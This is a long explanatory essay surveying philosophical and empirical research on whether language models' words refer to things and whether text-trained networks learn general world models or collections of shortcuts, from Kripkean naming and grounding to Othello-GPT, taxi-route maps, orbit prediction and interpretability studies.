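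Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models. Each "Peano" in the text a model learns from has a history that leads back to Peano, unlike the shapes in the ants' trail. If the model belongs to the community that uses the name, its "Peano" refers to him too, even if it has no experience of him and gets its facts wrong. They don't claim to have shown that models belong to that community, but they think that chatbots, which converse in fairly ordinary ways, look more like Luke than like the ants.

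The last example is Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and has contact with others only through a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to write "Get me out of here!" and to repeat the mistake about Peano. Most people would probably accept that Izzy is talking about Peano, but it is hard to tell whether they would do so because of the history of his words or because he is a human being who wants to get out. Only the first reason would apply to a model.

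The argument also implies that reference requires very little knowledge. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, so a model could refer to coconuts while knowing as little about them. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer, which leaves open whether the model itself refers to anything. Harnad could accept their conclusion and keep his own, because he complains in Skywritings that a model's words are grounded for us but not for the model. Baggio and Murphy, in a rejoinder to Mandelkern and Linzen, object that such histories account for only a narrow class of expressions, which would exclude words such as "although" that nobody introduced by pointing at something and naming it.

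### Does passing on a name take an intention?

In Kripke's chain, whoever picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you have started a new chain. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, apply a similar condition to words in general. They argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with the right intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions.

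Mandelkern and Linzen reply that much depends on how demanding the intention is. Luke intends to talk about whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but he still ends up talking about Peano. Speakers also can't need to think about reference or linguistic communities, because young children don't. The remaining possibility is an unspoken intention to use words as others use them. They leave open whether a model could have even that.

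In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch argues that names in a model's output refer as they usually do. According to Millière and Buckner, he holds that the speaker's intention is required only to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones. Developers build language models to reproduce the patterns in their training text, so the design keeps uses in line without any mental state. Jessica Pepp goes further in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025). Millière and Buckner report that she drops the intention condition altogether, citing children and people who refer to something involuntarily, and holds that mechanical repetition can pass on reference.

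An older example suggests that intentions matter less than Kripke thought. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood and used it for the island. Polo presumably meant to use the name as others did, yet it came to refer to the island anyway. So intending to use a name as others do isn't enough to preserve what it refers to, though it might still be necessary.

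Koch's reply works best for names that were already in the training text. It doesn't explain "Marion Starlight", a name GPT-4 made up for Robespierre, because there was no earlier use to preserve. For such cases, Millière and Buckner report, Pepp suggests a primitive ability to have a particular thing in mind, which a model might have without full intentions. Whether a model has this ability depends on what goes on inside it, so the history of a word can't establish it.

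Others accept that the output means something but explain it differently. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's chains and traces the meaning to the designers' intentions, an option that Lederman and Mahowald had found odd. *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025) calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial. Pepp's talk *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* distinguishes two kinds of meaning. Words get one from a speaker's beliefs and intentions and the other from the language itself. Human speech has both, but a model's output has only the second. This seems the most sensible view. It gives the model's sentences a meaning and a truth value, so a reader can say that a chatbot got something wrong without crediting it with having meant anything.

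### Five things called grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière want to know about more than the words in the output. They ask whether anything *inside* a network is about the world, and they find that researchers use "grounding" for five different things. Take the word "dog":

- Referential grounding connects it to dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to other representations in the same system, such as how a dog looks or how to pat one.
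- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure that they mean the same thing by it.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to a store of facts about dogs.

Only referential grounding connects the word "dog" to actual dogs. Harnad proposed grounding words in perception and action, but Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this just moves the problem, because something still has to make the inner picture represent a dog. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests that relational grounding could lead to referential grounding in language models. People's use of words to refer to things leaves traces in how the words relate to one another, and training might turn those traces into stable numerical relations inside the model.

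Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that an internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about the thing, and the process that shaped it must have kept it *because* it carried that information. Cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges meet both conditions, because evolution kept them for detecting edges. The second condition also makes it possible for a state to be mistaken, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Beckmann and Queloz discuss.

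Text can meet the first condition indirectly. Most people know of enriched uranium only from others, and a model could be connected to it in the same way, through what people write. The second condition is harder to meet, because next-token training rewards internal states for helping to predict words. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training changes this. When human raters reward a chatbot for accurate answers, its success depends on facts about the world, so training can preserve internal states because they carry information about the world.

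One difficulty with the argument that rewards connect words to things is that raters reward what they *believe* to be accurate. A model state that tracked the raters' opinions about uranium would earn the same reward as one that tracked uranium, except where the raters were wrong. The argument is stronger for reasoning models in mathematics and programming, where a program checks the answer instead of a rater. But those rewards concern numbers and code, so they do little to connect a word like "coconut" to coconuts.

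Coelho Mollo and Millière restate the argument in a 2026 post on the Brains Blog. A reader, Wojciech Kryszak, replies that engineers also tune industrial controllers until the controllers guide behaviour successfully. If tuning is enough, a thermostat's settings might be about temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they say that having states with content doesn't amount to understanding. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees with them that referential grounding is the kind that matters but argues that they haven't solved the problem.

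### What a picture adds

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that giving a model senses is neither necessary nor sufficient for its states to refer to things. They illustrate this with an imaginary implant, the sensorigraph, which records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth. Engineers train a network on the recordings of millions of people, and it learns to predict the next few seconds. The recordings would be far richer than text, but the network would still be learning from records of other people's contact with the world, as a language model does, so the two differ only in degree.

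Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same point about robots. In SayCan, a language model turned requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot to carry out. Nobody adjusted the language model according to whether the robot brought the apple, so the model learned nothing from the robot's successes and failures. In their 2026 post, they contrast this with newer models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on images, language and movements together. At least some of these models' internal states survive training because they help the robot do what it is supposed to do.

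An image generator learns from captioned pictures, which Bender and Koller allowed might teach some aspects of meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more skeptical. Their main example is CLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and captions into vectors. Training moves each picture's vector closer to its own caption's vector and away from those of other captions. This links the word "dog" to the way dogs look in photographs, which is a limited form of sensorimotor grounding. But they see nothing in the training that would give CLIP's states the function of representing dogs, and they consider DALL-E 2, a 2022 image generator, a poor candidate for such representation for the same reason.

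This verdict seems too harsh by their own standards. They tentatively suggest that learning to predict moves may be enough for a network like the Othello one to represent the board, because tracking the board is the most efficient way to predict moves. A diffusion model that has to remove heavy noise from a photograph of a dog might likewise do best by tracking how many legs a dog has and where they attach. If prediction can give internal states a function in the Othello network, it is hard to see why it couldn't in the diffusion model.

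Captioned pictures also connect words to things more directly than text does in one respect. Light from a dog produces a photograph of it, so the shape of the dog's ears reaches the network without anyone having described it. In text, a person has to notice the ears and find them worth mentioning. But a photograph doesn't show how heavy the dog is, and if the image generator gets the dog wrong, the only consequence for it is that its loss goes up.

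### Could anything think without senses?

Harnad's position suggests that a being that had never sensed anything couldn't mean anything either. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, examines a similar thesis about thought:

Necessarily, if S thinks at time t, then S was able to sense at t or at some earlier time.

The thesis covers every possible thinker, not just people. Even Aquinas, who held that everything in the human intellect comes through the senses, allowed that angels could think without them. Chalmers makes the thesis easy to satisfy by counting any input from outside, sensory experience or picture-like representation as sensing.

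Chalmers starts with a thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. A man comes into existence all at once, floating in still air, with his sight covered and his limbs spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna was sure that this man would affirm his own existence. The floating man still has the capacity to see and feel, so Chalmers imagines a being that never had that capacity, which he calls a pure thinker. It might judge that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers argues that since such a being seems conceivable, we should accept that it is possible unless someone finds a reason why it isn't.

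He then considers several possible reasons. Concepts might consist of sensory material, or thoughts might depend on the thinker's surroundings or on having a body. Each is plausible for some thoughts. Someone who has never seen colours probably can't fully grasp "red", and Putnam showed that what "water" means depends on what is in the rivers. But it is much less plausible that "two" depends on any of these things, and a single thought that doesn't is enough to refute the thesis.

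Chalmers's argument is weakest in its step from "conceivable" to "possible". Someone who thinks that arithmetic grows out of handling and counting things will say that Chalmers has imagined a calculator rather than a thinker. Chalmers answers that if human thinking turned out to have some hidden sensory ingredient, we could call what the machine does "schminking", and schminking would matter nearly as much as thinking. That is fair if schminking does everything that thinking does, but the two sides disagree partly about whether it could.

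Chalmers gives a more useful account of the limits. A pure thinker couldn't have the concept of Barack Obama, because it would have no connection to him. If it could also exchange text with people, it could pick up "Obama" and "water" from them, as Luke picked up "Peano". It still couldn't fully master "red", "loud" or "dancing". Its grasp of colour would be like that of Mary, an imaginary scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows colour only from books. It could know that red is closer to orange than to green, but not what red looks like. Chalmers claims only that a lack of senses wouldn't prevent language models from thinking, not that they do think.

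### The arrangement of colours

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether text-only models capture how colours are arranged. They used the names that 51 American English speakers had given to 330 colour chips, and placed the chips in CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two points reflects how different the colours look. They then checked whether several text-only models of the time produced similar vectors for the names of similar colours. The arrangement of the vectors matched the arrangement of the colours significantly, and the match was better for warm colours than for cool ones.

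Even if the arrangement of words matches the arrangement of things, the match may not show which word refers to which thing. Turning the labels on an evenly spaced colour wheel halfway round keeps every distance between them the same, but puts "red" where "green" was. Real colour space is less symmetrical, but the problem is general. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that philosophers have long known that a mapping between two structures is easy to find and doesn't by itself make one about the other. Something besides the match has to connect at least a few of the words to things.

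In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 a few colour words with their RGB codes, which specify how much red, green and blue light a screen should mix. Red, for example, is 255, 0, 0. They then asked for the codes of other colours. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that the largest version of GPT-3 did well and that its mistakes were intuitive.

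Lists of colour codes are all over the web, so GPT-3 might have memorised the answers. A companion experiment makes that explanation less likely. Patel and Pavlick drew small grids out of text characters, with one special character whose position stood for a direction such as "left" or "northeast". After a few examples, GPT-3 could name directions that the examples hadn't included. It could do this even when the grid was rotated, so memorising the usual position of north wouldn't have helped. Smaller models couldn't. This looks like Harnad's rule with a very small G₀, in which a few words tied to examples let the model place the rest. But the examples tied those words only to numbers and characters, and GPT-3 never had to pick out anything red.

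### Taste, touch and movement

Colour may be an easy case, because people talk about it a lot and it has a simple structure. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of sensations in six domains: pitch, loudness, colour, taste, consonant sounds and instrument timbre. The ratings correlated significantly with people's ratings in all six, and they reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral in which notes an octave apart lie close together. GPT-4, which had also learned from pictures, wasn't consistently better at colour than the models trained only on text.

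The prompts identified the colours by their web colour codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue. A model could therefore judge similarity partly by comparing digits. The result shows that much about sensations can be recovered from text and numbers, but people know more about sensations than how similar they are.

A larger comparison was less favorable to the models. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from two surveys, one of 829 people and one of 3,500. Some scales had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a word is. Others measured how much people experience what the word names through sight, touch or smell, or through movements of the hands, mouth or legs. The models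 resembled people most on the non-sensory scales, less on the sensory ones and least on the movement ones. Models also trained on pictures came closer to people on the scales related to vision.

One would expect this pattern if contact with the world supplies something that text leaves out. It fits Coelho Mollo and Millière's view less well, since the chatbots in the comparison had all had later training with human feedback. They could answer that a state can refer to kicking and still carry little information about it. Another possible explanation is that people usually don't write down what every reader already knows, such as which muscles they use to open a jar. If so, more detailed text might close the gap without giving the model a body.

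In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues had language models write programs that draw pictures, from simple shapes to whole scenes. The models could arrange several objects sensibly and improve a drawing when asked, though they never saw it. They were poor at textures and exact shapes, and they often failed to recognise from code the kinds of things they could draw. The researchers then trained a vision network entirely on pictures from such programs, and it learned features useful for recognising things in real photographs, so the programs contained information about how things look. Because many leading models now learn from pictures as well, a better drawing from a newer model wouldn't show what text alone can teach.

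### What people born blind know about colour

People who have been blind from birth also learn about colour from what others say. Harnad's critics often mention them, since it would be absurd to say that blind people don't know what they are talking about when they discuss colour. Two studies from Marina Bedny's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University show what blind people's knowledge of colour is like.

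In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 blind people and two groups of sighted people (20 and 35) to sort and order animals by size, height, shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially about everything except colour, the property sighted people found easiest to put into words. If blind people had mainly been remembering descriptions, such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour. Instead, they seemed to work out how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

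Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, then asked blind and sighted people why things have the colours they do. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups judged two bananas, or two stop signs, more likely to share a colour than two cars. They also made similar judgements about invented objects and gave similar explanations, for instance that a sign's colour has a purpose.

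A language model would probably show roughly the opposite strengths. It would almost certainly learn that bananas are yellow, because the fact appears so often in its training text. It is harder to establish whether the model has a theory of why things have the colours they do, because its training text also contains the explanations. The invented objects are therefore a better test, and a fair comparison would give models and blind people the same ones, with properties that no text describes.

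Even if the model did as well as the blind participants, Harnad wouldn't accept that text is enough. He argues in Skywritings that blind people ground what they hear in their own experience of touching, hearing and moving about, rather than in the experience of the sighted, and that this gives them enough words to build on. This is a good reason not to treat blind people as proof that text is enough. It also implies that experience of ripe and unripe fruit should help someone reason about the colours of fruit they have never heard of. If a text-only model reasoned about those colours as well as the blind participants did, such experience would no longer look necessary for that kind of reasoning.

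### Do text and pictures lead to the same place?

If text and photographs both carry traces of the same world, networks trained on either might end up organising it in the same way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models, and compared each item's nearest neighbours:

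alignment for one item = (neighbours shared by both models) ÷ k

Here k is the number of neighbours counted for each model. If k is 10 and the two models share two neighbours for a photograph of a harbour, the score is 0.2. When the scores were averaged over all items, better language models tended to align more closely with vision models. The best scores were only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues said they didn't know whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

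With about 1,000 items and ten neighbours each, two unrelated models would share about 10 ÷ 1,000, or 0.01, of their neighbours. A score of 0.16 is therefore far above chance, but far from showing that the models represent the world in the same way. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite an earlier comparison by other researchers, of 12 language models with 14 vision models, which found similar agreement by a different method. A simple linear mapping could convert one set of representations into the other, and the larger models matched better.

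Two later papers support only a weaker version of the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that some common measures give higher scores to larger networks even when the networks have nothing in common. After a correction for this, the apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, although the models still agreed about which items are neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the neighbour test with up to millions of items instead of about a thousand, and alignment fell substantially. In a small collection, a harbour's nearest neighbours may be any other pictures with boats, so two models can agree by sorting pictures into broad kinds. In a very large collection, they have to agree about which of thousands of harbours are most alike, and they mostly didn't. The newest language models also didn't continue the trend towards closer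 alignment.

The remaining agreement is about broad kinds, which is still more than a learner with only a Chinese dictionary should manage. It might come from the world itself, as Huh and colleagues suggest, or from people, who decide both what to photograph and what to write about. Either way, the text contains more than relations among arbitrary shapes. But it doesn't seem to contain the fine detail of a picture, which is consistent with the poor textures in the drawings that Sharma and colleagues collected.

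### How many words would someone have to show it?

Some of these positions can't be tested against one another. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument depends on where words come from, so no test score could affect it. Chalmers expects a text-only thinker to lack the full concept of red however well it does on tests. But Harnad and those who think text already supplies most of what words mean disagree about how much a model would still have to learn if someone connected it to a camera, and that can be measured.

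Coelho Mollo and Millière report that a simple linear map from a vision network into a language model is often enough to produce accurate captions. But fitting such a map normally takes a large collection of captioned pictures, and the captions cover most ordinary words, so this result doesn't show how well the model could connect words to things with only a few captioned pictures.

A sharper test would freeze a model trained only on text and connect it to a vision network trained without captions. The researchers would fit the connection using pictures for just 50 words, then test whether the model could pick out what hundreds of other words refer to, including textures and movements. They would repeat the test with a language model trained on scrambled text, to see how much the vision network contributed by itself. By Harnad's count, 50 words are far too few to define the rest of the dictionary.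 If the first model could still pick out corduroy, a limp and a coconut, and the second couldn't, then the first had already learned from text how those words are related to the 50, and had needed pictures for only those few words to connect the others to things. If it needed pictures for each new word before it could pick out what the word refers to, then Harnad would be right that more text had not helped it connect words to things.

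## Whether text models learn rules or collect shortcuts

If a language model needed pictures of only 50 words to pick out corduroy, it would have learned a great deal from text about how words are related. It might have learned general rules, like the one formula that EQUATION, the falling-object program, uses for every fall, or it might have collected thousands of shortcuts that each work in a few cases. Rules and shortcuts can produce the same answers on an ordinary test. To tell them apart, researchers have trained networks on games, taxi routes and orbits, where they know the true rules, then tested the networks on unusual cases and examined their internal workings.

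### Carrying information and using it

Millière and Buckner report that scientifically minded theories of representation have mostly converged on two conditions. An internal state must carry reliable information about what it represents, and the system must use that information to guide its behavior. Probes test the first condition, and causal interventions test the second.

As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, a state can be wrong only if it has a function. For example, some of a frog's neurons respond to flies and occasionally to bees, but responding to a bee is an error only if the neurons' function is to track flies.

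### Othello from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 grid. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares. The network never saw a board or the rules, and nothing in its input marked C4 as a neighbour of C5. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

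The network did more than memorise games. When the researchers excluded one of the four possible opening moves from the training games, only 0.02% of the network's predictions on games it had never seen were illegal.

They then trained a probe to read from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, while the same kind of probe misclassified about 26% when applied to an untrained network. The trained network therefore carried information about the board.

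To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers changed the color of discs on its internal board. For example, if a white disc stood on E6, they adjusted the network's activity until the probe read that square as black. This changes which moves are legal, so a network that relied on its internal board should now predict the legal moves on the altered one. Compared with those moves, the network's predictions wrongly included or left out an average of 2.68 moves per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, which is hard to explain by memory of past games.

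The probe that Li and colleagues used was fairly complex, so it might have done some of the work itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description. The network doesn't record discs as black or white but as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of whoever moves next. A much simpler probe for these categories was right about 99.6% of squares. To flip a disc, the researchers only had to add a vector:

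new activity = old activity + α × (direction for "mine")

The push, whose strength is set by the number α, left 0.10 errors on average. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), networks that learn chess from lists of moves track the board in a similar way.

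### Many local rules

Othello-GPT can't follow a list of moves the way a person probably would, by setting up the opening position and updating it after each move. It has eight layers, and building each position from the previous one would take about one layer per move, in a game of up to 60 moves.

Later research suggests that the model uses what Millière and Buckner call a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict. For example, one unit in the network responds when someone has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the internal board towards showing the opponent's discs on B4, C4 and D4. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It is also sometimes wrong, because the disc on B4 may belong to the other player, and later layers have to correct the mistake.

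Nanda and colleagues also found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves before it had computed the whole board. With few empty squares left, simpler cues may be enough to identify legal moves. But even late in the game, editing the internal board changed the predicted moves as expected.

Othello-GPT therefore builds a general representation from local rules. It can track boards that were not in its training data, so it is not a look-up table. But it has no single procedure that guarantees the right answer, and a missing or faulty rule might cause errors only in rare positions.

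An ordinary test could easily miss such a gap. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 rows high, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full.

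### Taxi routes and street maps

Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi trips in Manhattan. Each example gave a start, a destination and the compass directions between them, and the networks learned to predict the next direction. One network learned from the shortest routes and another from random walks, which often loop back. On new trips, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

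The researchers then drew the streets that would have to exist for the second network's directions to work. Some ran in impossible directions, and others would have had to pass over their neighbours on bridges. For comparison, the researchers drew a second map from correct directions, with random errors added at the same rate as the network's. That map looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's mistakes were not just random.

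They also forced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. The table combines these results with a later measurement by Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), who looked inside the same networks in *World Modeling in Transformers*.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
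| Valid routes with 10% of turns replaced | 6% | 100% |
| Valid routes with 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 51% |
| Intersections identifiable from the network's activity at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 99.6% |

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true street map. Beckmann and colleagues disagree about the random-walk network. They could identify nearly every intersection from its activity, and they recovered most of the streets between intersections. They also showed that the network used this map by changing its internal record of its position to a different intersection next to the destination. The network then chose the correct turn from the new position in 93% of cases. When they put in a random intersection instead, it made that turn only 8% of the time.

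The network produced impossible streets because it sometimes lost track of its position, which can happen even with a perfect map. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in a space too small to keep them fully separate, so the activity for different intersections overlaps. Training trips typically began nine turns from the destination, but those in the drawing test typically began 32 turns away. On long trips, the signal for the true position sometimes became so weak that the network chose a turn that was legal only at some other intersection. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

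The network trained on shortest routes seems to lack most of the map. The training trips are probably the main reason. Shortest routes tend to follow the same few streets, so a network can predict them well without learning the rest, while random walks go down every side street. Size doesn't explain the failure, because a third network, as large as the random-walk one but trained on slightly varied shortest routes, did almost as badly. The random-walk network also had far more training data, which may have helped. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. A network trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced unusual moves, but one trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly.

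Next-token training can therefore produce either a map or a set of shortcuts, depending partly on the data. Human writing is more like the championship games than the random walks, because people choose their words for a purpose. This is a reason to expect gaps in what a language model learns from it, although the huge amount and variety of text should fill many of them.

### Planetary orbits

Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, and Newton later explained why with a law of gravity:

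F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

The force F between two bodies depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them. G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict a planet's path, but Newton's law also applies to tides, falling apples and rockets.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network would get from predictions to the law. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how well predictions fit, and 1 is a perfect fit.) The researchers then gave it some further training on the force acting on each planet. A network that already relied on Newton's law should have learned this easily, but its predictions were poor. When they searched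 for the formula that best described those predictions in five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas. One of them was:

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

This leaves out distance. For comparison, the researchers gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, and they recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time.

One difficulty with the test was that a planet's path around a much heavier sun reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass, which the force depends on. But a network that relied on Newton's law could still have correctly predicted how the force changes with distance.

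*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure partly to how the data represented space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Neighbouring positions therefore began training with vectors no more alike than those of distant positions, and the network never fully learned which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead, and added a little noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

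Their results depended on how many earlier positions the network received as input. With 100, a probe could recover the shape of the ellipse from the network's activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (0.9). With only two, a probe could recover the force almost perfectly (0.999), but the shape of the ellipse less well. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

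This shows that the information was in the network, but not that the network used it, because Liu and colleagues didn't change the force represented inside the network to see whether the predicted orbit changed too. In their simulations, the force depended only on the planet's position, which the network received as input. They also gave the network a strong hint by choosing two positions, because they already knew that Newton's equation needs only two.

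The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately than the Newtonian one. An ellipse is the exact path of one planet around one sun, so it is a good rule for those cases. That rule would fail if a second star passed by, and would then look like a shortcut. Whether a pattern is a rule or a shortcut therefore depends on which cases it has to cover.

### Inside full-scale language models

Researchers have also found fairly general mechanisms in large language models, although ordinary language has no board or street map to check a network against. Millière and Buckner describe one that tracks which properties belong to which things. If a text places Alice in Paris and Bob in Rome, the model adds one vector to its representations of both "Alice" and "Paris", and a different vector to those of "Bob" and "Rome". The shared vector marks each person and city as a pair. Because the vectors don't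 depend on the particular names, the same mechanism can link a person and a city that never appeared together in the training text.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at some of its answers. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active first and helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". But they also found a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a two-step inference and a shortcut at the same time.

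The same study traced how the model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, another calculated the final digit from the 6 and the 9, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, as taught in school. This fits Vallor's claim that a model invents its account of its reasoning afterwards. But the model did have a method, and it used parts of that method for other sums too. The researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these may be unusually clear cases.

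A model can also have a good representation and fail to use it. Lepori and colleagues, in a 2026 paper cited by Beckmann and colleagues, found that language models sometimes learn a representation from their prompt but don't use it when a task requires it. Similarly, a model's knowledge about a subject can outweigh its mechanism for judging the form of an argument. Millière and Buckner point out that people have a similar weakness, since they are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. Such mistakes therefore don't show that a model or a person lacks the rule.

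### Are the structures real?

Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026), in *Reify This*, object that this kind of research mistakes statistical artefacts for things, an error they call reification. They compare it to the early history of IQ. Psychologists such as Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on different mental tests were correlated. They used factor analysis to summarise the correlations in a single number, then treated that number as a measurement of something in the head called intelligence.

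But factor analysis can find a common factor in almost any data. Weatherby and colleagues take this argument from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and give oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews as examples. They add that researchers at different AI laboratories disagree about what internal representations are and how to find them.

Probes are vulnerable to this objection. Millière and Buckner describe probes that seemed to detect whether a language model represented a statement as true, but did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. The probes had evidently picked up something that only correlated with truth in the original examples.

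The objection is weaker against experiments that intervene on the model. Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc in the model's internal representation of the board and see the predicted moves change, whereas Spearman couldn't raise a pupil's common factor to see whether marks improved. The Othello board also exists independently of any statistical method, so the researchers could check the representation they found against the actual board.

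Researchers usually name a feature in a large language model after looking at the texts that activate it, but a different name might fit those texts equally well. The swap from Texas to California is a good test of the names because, if they are right, the model should give one particular new answer. The name "grief" deserves less trust if the only evidence for it is that the feature is active in sad passages.

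### New combinations of words

Behavioural experiments with artificial languages can show how far a model's rules extend, because researchers control exactly which combinations the model has seen. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers were nearly perfect at putting known words into familiar structures but, in early tests, failed almost completely when the structure was new. For example, a network might learn from sentences like "Emma saw the cake on the table", where "on the table" modifies the object, and then have to interpret "The cake on the table burned", where it modifies the subject. Later researchers found that the format of the answers had caused some of these failures. When they changed the format but kept the meaning, transformers did much better, which showed that the earlier tests had underestimated them.

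Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks either can't explain how anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry", or can explain it only by imitating a system of symbols and rules. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tried to show that neural networks can explain this ability. They trained a transformer on a long series of small invented languages. In one of these, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so "dax fep" would mean three red circles. They gave the network a few examples from each language, and it had to work out the rest. According to Millière and Buckner, it became as accurate as people and made similar kinds of mistakes.

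Critics replied that the network failed on small variations. For example, it couldn't handle more repetitions than appeared in its training, and its success depended on which word was paired with which meaning. Someone who understands "three times" needs very little help with "six times". The network had learned to pick up new vocabulary within certain limits, which is more than memorisation but less than a rule that applies everywhere. The mistakes it shared with people support it as a model of human learning, but they aren't evidence that it follows a rule reliably.

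### Defining a concept and applying it

A model may also be able to state a rule but not follow it. In a 2025 paper, *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues asked chatbots to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology and then apply them. About 94% of the definitions were correct, but the models often failed to recognise, produce or correctly edit examples. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme.

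The paper's title refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. The paper argues that a short exam can measure a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who can explain the ABAB rhyme scheme, for example, can nearly always write a verse in it. If models misunderstand in ways that no person would, the same exam is much weaker evidence about them. A correct definition is still some evidence of understanding, but a fair test must also ask the model to apply the concept.

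*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) compares how often a language model's choices worked with how often its explanations were right. In one task, the model chose settings for a compiler with little information about what happened inside the machine. Its choices worked 31 percentage points more often than its explanations were right. In the other, it adjusted the settings used to train another model and received informative measurements. Its explanations were right 30 points more often than its choices worked. Two tasks can't show that the amount of information caused the difference. Neither gap necessarily means that the model lacks understanding, since cyclists usually can't explain how they keep their balance, and a doctor can correctly diagnose a disease that she can't cure.

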